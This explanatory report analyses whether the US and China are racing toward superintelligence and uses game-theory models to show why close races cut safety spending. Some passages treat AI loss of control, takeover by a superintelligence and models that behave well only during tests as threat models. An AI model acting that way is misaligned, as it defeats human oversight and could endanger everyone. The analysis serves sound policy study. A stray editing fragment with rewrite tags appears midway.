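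The nearest Chinese equivalent is one line from April 2023, when the Politburo, the party's top two dozen leaders, said the country should attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI and guard against its risks. *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". It is the standard Chinese word for the G in AGI, but it can also describe an ordinary chatbot that does many jobs.

Chinese companies are much more explicit. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, which he thought might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further at the company's conference in September 2025, describing AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence that could improve itself as the final goal. His talk of superintelligence was partly a sales pitch, as it often is from American executives. Alibaba rents out computing power, and Wu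 used the same speech to announce that it would spend more on data centres.

Government policy gives far more attention to putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which covers factories, farms, hospitals and public services, aims to have AI agents and devices in use across 70% of key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The results are visible in industry, where China installs 54% of the world's new factory robots, according to Graylin.

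China's emphasis on cheap, useful AI is weaker evidence about its intentions than it looks, because a government with too few chips to win a race to superintelligence would have good reason to promote such AI whatever it wanted in the long run. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to both the constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. If the chip shortage ended, it would be easier to tell which mattered more.

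### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at the University of Cambridge, has called the race to superintelligence a dangerous fiction. He argues that there is little sign of the Chinese government trying to reach superintelligence first to dominate others, and that the idea comes mostly from Americans. Some of them believe it, and others gain from it because a company racing China can ask for public money and light regulation. He sees a danger that China will come to believe the story too and start racing because it thinks the United States already is.

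Arbel and Tokson object to the race on different grounds, focusing less on what Beijing wants than on whether anyone could win. They argue that the race to the moon ended when someone landed there, but AI has no such endpoint, and whatever the leader discovers soon spreads to its rival. They accept that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the best lithography machines, have stayed under one country's control for decades. But those depend on factories and on skills that take workers years to acquire, while much of what makes an AI model good can be copied from papers or from the model's answers.

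They also consider the main exception, an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. They doubt this will happen, because returns usually diminish and because chips and electricity would limit the pace. This part of their argument is the most open to challenge, because the United States has more chips than China, so a hardware limit might preserve its lead. The mere possibility of such an AI could also be enough to make the two governments race.

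Arbel and Tokson could be right that there is no prize even if both governments are racing for one, and Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right that only one country is trying to win even if the prize is real. Neither argument denies that companies in both countries compete to build the most capable AI, but it is in doubt whether a second government is racing.

### What a state race would look like

Governments can easily lie about their aims, so their actions are better evidence of whether they are trying to reach superintelligence first. The Manhattan Project suggests some signs to look for. The US government kept the atomic bomb project secret, gave it scarce materials ahead of other users and controlled where its scientists went.

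| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Companies keep the weights and methods of their best models to themselves, mostly for commercial reasons. | Many companies publish their models' weights and detailed papers on their methods. |
| State-directed compute | Companies own most of it. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme begun in November 2025, connects national laboratories' computers for scientific research. | The state decides who may import Nvidia chips and urges companies to use Chinese ones. No pooled project is publicly known. |
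| Restrictions on staff | AI researchers can generally travel as they like. | Officials reportedly told leading AI executives in 2025 to avoid visiting the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. |

Chinese companies' practice of giving away their models' weights is the strongest evidence against a secret race. A government that thought its companies were close to a decisive weapon would hardly allow it. Graylin attributes this openness to commercial competition, with Alibaba using free models to attract cloud customers and DeepSeek using them to attract researchers. He also says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's work before January 2025. But companies that release models to win customers may stop once they have enough, and Alibaba has been debating whether to stop. If Chinese companies began keeping their best models to themselves, it would be hard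 to tell at first whether they were doing so for profit or on the state's orders.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports also suggest that it is not rushing to build superintelligence first. A government in a hurry would take every good chip it could get, but Beijing turned many away to protect its own chipmakers. That policy makes sense for a country that expects the contest to last for decades.

The travel restrictions are the one sign that is stronger in China. They show that Beijing regards its AI experts as valuable and fears losing them or their secrets. It might also fear that the United States would have them arrested, as Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. Beijing could have all of these motives without planning to build superintelligence.

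The US government's rhetoric goes further than its programme. The president says that whoever wins will win everything, and has set up a Super Intelligence Force, but private companies still decide what to build and pay for nearly all of it. Even so, someone in Beijing could conclude from the spending, the export controls and the commission's report that a state race had begun.

The most important sign to watch for in China is the pooling of compute into a single project. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute, split evenly among five companies, and China has one. Each American company has 1.8 units, so a Chinese project that took over all of the country's compute would be more than half the size of any American rival, even though China as a whole was far behind. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side can easily suspect the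 other of such a project.

China would struggle to hide a very large AI project, though. Matching Colossus 2 with Huawei's 910C chips would take about 1.5 million of them, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. A smaller secret project is possible, and whether outsiders could reliably detect it matters for any treaty. Epoch AI learned a good deal about Horinger from the cooling towers on its roofs.

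## Why would a close race lead both sides to spend less on safety?

The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, so a developer that spent an extra six months testing a model could lose its lead to one that skipped the tests. Each side knows the other is tempted to skip tests, so both may skip tests that both would rather run. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when this would happen. Nobody can measure the inputs well enough to calculate the real chance of a disaster, but game-theory models show which facts about the rivalry matter most.

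### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets ten years. If both talk, each gets five. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, he goes free instead of serving one year, and if the other talks, he serves five years instead of ten. So both talk and serve five years, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) credits Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher with devising the game at RAND in 1950.

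Two suspects who both talk are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can do better by changing only his own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. If everyone drives on the left, for example, no driver gains by switching to the right, and the same is true the other way round.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so adding safety slows the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

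A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, each one's expected payoff is:

(chance of winning × own safety) + (chance of losing × rival's safety × (1 − e))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has a capability of 0.8 and China 0.5, that both know this, and that enmity is 0.6. If both chose full safety, their scores would be −0.2 and −0.5. The United States would win and receive a payoff of 1, while China would receive 0.4. Full safety is not an equilibrium, because China could cut its safety to just under 0.7, win the race and receive almost 0.7 instead.

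The United States has to cut its own safety until China would gain nothing by overtaking it. This happens at a safety level of 0.5, which gives the United States a score of 0.3. China could beat that only by going below 0.2, and its system would then have less than a 20% chance of working. If China stays behind, it has a 50% chance of receiving 0.4, for an expected value of 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. The United States wins with a 50% chance of disaster, and each country expects half of what it would have got if both had chosen full safety.

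In general, when both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This gives the following chances of disaster:

| Gap in capability | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

A close race is dangerous in this model because the country behind can get in front by giving up very little safety. This is a serious argument for widening the American lead, for instance with export controls, since a country that is far enough ahead can be careful without losing its lead. But the chance of disaster depends only on the ratio of the gap to enmity. If the controls widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 and raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, that chance would still be 50%. A Chinese lead of the same size would also be exactly as safe as an American one,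 because the model leaves out who the leader is and what it would do with its AI.

The high-enmity column is hard to believe if a disaster would kill everyone, because even a bitter defeat would then be much better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster at 0, no worse than the worst defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets a disaster be worse than the worst defeat, which can make stopping rational.

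### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more to winning than skimping on safety does.

The simplest case is a race in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by the maximum capability. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times enmity. But the cut also adds a little risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by (enmity × n), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

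The formulas for all three cases give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When they know every team's capability, two strong teams that are close together will both cut corners. The last row shows an exception, where enmity and the maximum are both low and it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

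Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability and the maximum possible capability is high, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

### Adding luck

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same payoffs but adds luck, which matters less as a number called decisiveness rises. A team whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's has a 57% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 82% if it is 5 and 95% if it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results become the same as those in *Racing to the Precipice*.

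They agree that enmity raises the risk, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gains a country little if luck decides the winner. They disagree about the effect of countries knowing each other's capabilities. In their main example, this knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous, because a country that fears it is behind keeps taking risks.

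The AI race is probably fairly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and progress is predictable, and more compute has improved AI models quite reliably. The researchers also think races become more decisive towards the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the bomb would take. They later tested it even though Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which the project's own calculations had found improbable.

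They use the missile race to show the harm secrecy can do. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force thought the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only 4, compared with its own 40. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit. The missile race was also largely about numbers, while the model describes a race to be first with something new.

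Emery-Xu and colleagues also change the model so that the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, as it could if the country in second place lost control of its own AI system. Both countries then spend even less on safety, because each benefits less from its own care.

### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues reduce the choice to two options: develop AGI at a normal pace, or accelerate by taking resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the cautious one still has some chance x of coming first. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20, c is 10 and x is 20%. The expected payoffs, with the American one first, are:

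| | China is cautious | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| The US is cautious | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| The US accelerates | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 24 here, is greater than c.

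If the loss from the danger were 30, accelerating alone would bring only 54, and neither country would want to abandon joint caution. But joint acceleration would also be an equilibrium, because a country that was cautious alone would get 6 instead of 30. Like drivers choosing a side of the road, each country would need to be confident about what the other would do.

The difference between A and B works much like enmity and has the same effect. But the RAND model treats the two countries as equally capable, so it can't show why a close race would be worse than a lopsided one. It also assumes that the full harm falls on both countries if even one accelerates, which makes caution useless once a rival has done so. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change their results. If a second reckless country added to the danger, as seems likely, there would be more reason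 to stay cautious.

### Rivals who can respond to each other

Countries can change their safety level as a race goes on, so Abraham and colleagues have a second version of their model with many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and AI earns money in the meantime. In this version, two countries can agree to be cautious, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats.

Suppose that, in addition to the payoffs in the table, each country earns 5 in every round without AGI if both are cautious and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country that keeps the agreement can expect a total of 105, and one that breaks it can expect 82. If the chance is 50%, keeping the agreement is worth 65 and breaking it is worth 66.5. The threat of retaliation works only while both countries expect the contest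 to go on for some time, so restraint gets harder to maintain as they come to believe AGI is close.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. At moderate levels, both racing and restraint are stable. At high levels, a firm does better not to race all the time, even if its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China.

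Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in their model, since a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to reach the opposite conclusion because each player in it makes a single choice, so finding out that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. When players can respond to each other, knowing a rival's capabilities also lets them catch a cheat. That is closer to the real situation, so the case for the two governments knowing more about each other's AI is stronger than the older model suggests.

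text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
- Most of the original was already plain, so the changes are small.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
People respond to each other when they play such a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe moves made a later setback more likely. Players made about as many unsafe moves when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent did. Falling behind seemed to have the same effect, though the evidence for that was weaker. The researchers had not planned to test for either pattern. In the game, setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt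 everyone.

### How much the loser loses

This pressure exists even if the winner doesn't take everything, but it weakens as the loser has less to lose. If discoveries in AI soon spread to rivals, as Arbel and Tokson think, enmity would be low and safety therefore higher. Coming second can even have advantages. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experiments, although a first-mover advantage can still make them release AI too early.

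At the other extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a race in which the winner gets nearly everything and a disaster would hit everyone. In that race, greater danger widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AI even though they expect to end up worse off. In the RAND model, by contrast, joint caution is stable if the potential harm is great enough. Leaders' beliefs about the value of winning may therefore matter as much as their beliefs about the danger.

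### Companies inside each country

An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company, so a bigger lead over China would not give the company much more time to work on safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms join the race. If enough firms join, they race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Merging the American projects would remove some of this pressure, but it would also make it easier for a small group to seize power.

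*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing labs with three that follow a common rule on how much compute goes into making AI more capable. The racing labs get from AI that can automate programming to AI that outdoes the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, this takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not findings, and the comparison between the two cases is more informative. If every racing lab had to use a quarter of its compute for safety, the risk would fall only to 54%, so in this model slowing down reduces the risk much more than putting more compute into safety.

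Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that a firm that convincingly commits to caution can get its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the safer pace if they all published their discoveries immediately. A lab that has to share every discovery cannot get ahead by cutting corners, so it has no reason to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* instead implies that such sharing would be disastrous, because it would completely close the gap between labs. Chinese companies share much less than this when they release open-weight models, since the models come out with a delay and the companies can keep some research private.

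### If safety makes AI more useful

Most of these results depend on safety slowing a developer down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states explicitly that rivalry drives alignment down to a bare minimum if alignment holds back the growth of capability. Often, alignment doesn't hold it back. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained on human feedback to those from a model more than 100 times its size. Training on human feedback also makes models better behaved. Customers want AI that does what they ask, and armies have even more reason to want this.

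The danger depends heavily on how much safety slows a team down. In the example with the United States at 0.8 and China at 0.5, suppose that each unit of safety slowed a team by only half a unit. If the United States chose full safety, China could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, which would make winning worth less to it than the 0.4 it could get by staying behind. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. If safety made a team faster, safety and speed would not conflict, and even bitter enemies would choose as much safety as they could get.

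Cheaper or better safety work could lead countries to take more risks, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to maintain.

Only some kinds of safety work help sell a product. A company will train its model to follow instructions whether or not it has a rival. It has much less reason to hold back a finished model for months while outside experts look for hidden loyalties or for signs that the model behaves well only during tests. Such a delay matters most to a company or country in a close race, because a rival could overtake it in that time.

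## When would stopping serve each country's own interest?

If the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing even when it knows its rival has stopped, so a limit would require both to act against their own interests. But if losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough, a country whose rival had stopped would want to stop too, out of self-interest. Either country might still race for fear of being the only one to stop.

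### The trust dilemma

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather share a stag, but a hunter who tries for the stag while the other hunter chases a rabbit goes hungry.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this to superintelligence. In their example, with the American payoff first, the payoffs are:

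| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US stops | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| The US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country does best by doing whatever the other does. Stopping is the better bet for the United States if it sees more than a one in nine chance that China will stop. That threshold is low because the reward for joint restraint, 10, is much larger than anything else in the table. If the reward were 3, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

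This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have to deter a country that wants to cheat, while in a trust dilemma they only have to reassure a country that would rather comply. Abraham and colleagues allow that the two countries could be in either situation, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing implies a trust dilemma.

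### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

The case for an American crash programme rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow if both were true, without defending either.

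A Chinese government that expected to end up at America's mercy might attack the American project before it was finished. China might not attack if it failed to see what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that is supposed to leave time for safety work.

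Suppose the United States finished building superintelligence anyway. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, because rivals would have time to catch up or intervene if it improved gradually. But developers would then have very little time to work out how to control it, and losing control would be especially dangerous because the system could defeat any army. Even if the system obeyed, whoever gave it orders could use it to take over the United States.

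This is a good argument against people who hold both assumptions, as Leopold Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker against someone who just wants American companies to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

The last step of Katzke and Futerman's argument is weak. They claim that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both countries prefer not to build, but their own example suggests otherwise. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A Chinese superintelligence would leave the United States at the mercy of either China or the superintelligence itself. A government that cares only about survival considers these outcomes as bad as losing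 control of its own system, so it builds. It would stop only if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

The answer therefore depends on how much worse it would be to lose control than to lose to the rival. People have disagreed about similar choices before. When physicists considered whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who apply the slogan's view to AI might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

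### A model of a moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. Roussel and colleagues studied when stopping would be in a country's interest. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but their mathematics is simple enough to check.

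Each country decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or race. Four quantities affect the decision:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start, with 0 meaning that the countries are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, is 0 if coming second is as good as coming first, and 1 if the loser gets nothing. It works like enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*.
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe victory, which is worth 1. If C is 2, a catastrophe is worth −2.
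- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead counts. The larger it is, the closer the race is to a coin toss.

A country that pauses has a safety level, s, of 1, so its AI is perfectly safe. A country that races has an s of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. In exchange, it gains 0.15 in capability. The chance that the leader wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/σ)), where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x, and the gap includes any gain from racing. Each country's expected payoff is:

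chance of winning × [own s − (1 − own s) × C] + chance of losing × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s) × C]

A catastrophe costs both countries C, whichever of them causes it.

Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each country. In the formulas below, k is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, s is 0.85, and B, which measures how much racing helps, is (1 − s)/σ.

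- A country stops if its rival stops when C is at least W × k × (1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.
- It stops even if its rival races when C is at least s × W × k × (exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

These thresholds produce four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What each country prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | The danger is great enough that both want to pause. | Both pause. |
| Trust | Each wants to pause if the other does, and to race if the other does. | Both pause or both race. |
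| Subversion | The leader wants to pause and the follower wants to race. | Only the follower races. |
| Preemption | Both want to race. | Both race. |

### Two equal countries

Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. Then k is 0.5 and B is 1.5. The first threshold is 0.5 × 0.777 / 0.15 − 1, or about 1.6. The second is 0.85 × 0.5 × 3.48 / 0.15 − 1, or about 8.9.

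So if C is below 1.6, both countries race, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 8.9, each stops whatever the other does. In the wide range between these values they are in a trust dilemma. With C at 2, for example, the payoffs are:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| The US races | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

Pausing together is only slightly better than racing against a rival that has paused, so each country would have to be at least 79% sure that the other would pause before doing so itself. If C were 5, 20% would be enough. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that greater danger reduces the trust required, but near the threshold the two countries would still need to trust each other a lot.

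It also shows how much their argument depends on C. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0, and in this example it would race. A country that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time, so such a government would prefer to pause only if racing ended in catastrophe at least 39% of the time. Katzke and Futerman could reply that they also count war and a coup at home as catastrophes, but they would need to show that these dangers add up to about 39%, which is far more than "non-negligible".

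Luck and a smaller prize both make stopping easier:

| Two equal countries | Stops if its rival stops | Stops even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Doubling σ makes luck matter more, so a country gains less by cutting corners and loses less if its rival cuts them. That is why the second threshold falls so far.

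### A leader and a follower

The United States is ahead of China, so equal countries may be the wrong example. Suppose instead that the gap is 0.2, with σ at 0.1, W at 1 and C at 2. The leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice.

Once C exceeds 1.35, the leader stops regardless of what the follower does, because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks. The follower won't stop, even if the leader does, unless C exceeds 3.56. With C at 2, the leader therefore stops and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The chance of catastrophe is 5.7%, compared with 15% if both raced.

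If the gap were 0.4, the follower would still race, but it would win so rarely that the chance of catastrophe would be only 1.1%. Here too, a large lead makes the race safer, provided the leader slows down. Aschenbrenner makes this point when he says a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety.

The leader would also benefit from compensating the follower for stopping. Its expected value is 0.51 if the follower races and 0.88 if both pause, while the follower gains only 0.09 by racing. If the loser could count on about a third of the value of winning, both countries would pause. The United States might offer China a share of the wealth or medicine that a superintelligence produced. But China would have to believe that an American government with a superintelligence would keep that promise, and it would have strong reason to doubt this if, as assumed here, the United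 States had a decisive military advantage.

### How much the assumptions matter

The 15% risk is a guess based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite one of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. The median estimates for extinction itself are often near 5%. The surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about a government racing against a rival. The thresholds are very sensitive to this number. If racing always gives the same gain in speed, two equal countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 have these thresholds:

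| Risk from racing | Stops if its rival stops | Stops even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | C above 38 | C above 171 |
| 5% | C above 6.8 | C above 32 |
| 15% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 30% | C above 0.3 | C above 3.1 |

The model also overstates the case for pausing because it assumes pausing is perfectly safe. If careful development still carried a 5% risk and racing carried 15%, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.7.

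In the model, if both countries pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, safely, so two equal countries each keep a 50% chance of victory. "Pausing" here means a slower and more careful race, which is more attractive than a permanent ban, under which neither country wins. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, assumes instead that nobody builds a superintelligence if both sides pause. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, the two countries are then in a trust dilemma if the catastrophe would be at least 5.7 times as bad as victory would be good.

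That figure can't be compared directly with the 1.6 from Roussel and colleagues' formula, because the post measures gains and losses from the present situation, while the formula measures them from a safe defeat. If a country considers the present halfway between defeat and victory, 5.7 is equivalent to a C of 2.3. If it considers the present only a quarter of the way from defeat to victory, it would need a C of 4. A country satisfied with the world as it is therefore has more reason to accept a lasting ban than one that expects superintelligence to fix its problems.

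In the model by Roussel and colleagues, somebody always wins, so σ measures luck, much as decisiveness does in the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. A σ of 0.1 is a decisiveness of 10. Roussel and colleagues instead describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such doubt makes a moratorium more likely. Their formula doesn't support this, because if superintelligence were impossible, neither choice would matter, and doubt on that point would therefore leave the thresholds unchanged. The AI race is probably fairly decisive, so 0.1 is a better guess than 0.2, which makes a moratorium harder to reach.

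A more serious problem is that each country moves only once. Racing gives a fixed gain of 0.15, however long the other side pauses. In reality, a follower that kept working while the leader paused would eventually overtake it, so the leader would have to reconsider every few months. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect a pause to make sense only until extra safety work becomes less valuable than getting ahead of the rival. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated decisions could also help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

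Both countries in the model also put the same value on C, and each knows that the other does. Suppose instead that C is 5 for China but 1 for the United States, and that the two countries are otherwise equal. The United States races whatever China does. China would pause if the United States did, but it won't pause alone, so it races too. A moratorium therefore requires both governments to take the danger seriously, and each to believe that the other does.

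The model also leaves out secret cheating. Above the first threshold, a country has no wish to cheat if its rival has really stopped, but it may suspect the rival of cheating, and inspectors would have to reduce that suspicion. An American president who signed an agreement because he feared a catastrophe could also lose the next election to someone who doesn't fear one and would have good reason to break the agreement.

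A ruler also does not always want what is best for the country. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a superintelligence might let the person in charge live almost forever. That would make winning worth far more to the ruler than to the people who shared the risk.

### Do leaders think the danger is growing?

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would bring a moratorium closer. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024: open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's order on AI safety, the British summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. Some of it concerns how likely a catastrophe is rather than how bad it would be. They model the two separately, though an increase in either makes stopping more attractive.

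The American public has stayed worried about AI. In an October 2025 poll cited in the LessWrong post, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity, and in February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. Company heads have become more outspoken. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said no competitive pressure could justify recklessness.

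When Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's order. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Someone who believes this puts the risk of catastrophe from racing near zero. Even if he put it at 1%, he would join a pause only if he thought a catastrophe would be at least 38 times as bad as victory would be good.

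Trump has softened a little since. In mid-October he accepted that developing superintelligence needed some oversight (Коммерсантъ, *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ*, 2026). His new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But he had announced the force as a way to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). By 9 November he was saying that the risks were exaggerated and that people could control them (РИА Новости, *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать*, 2026).

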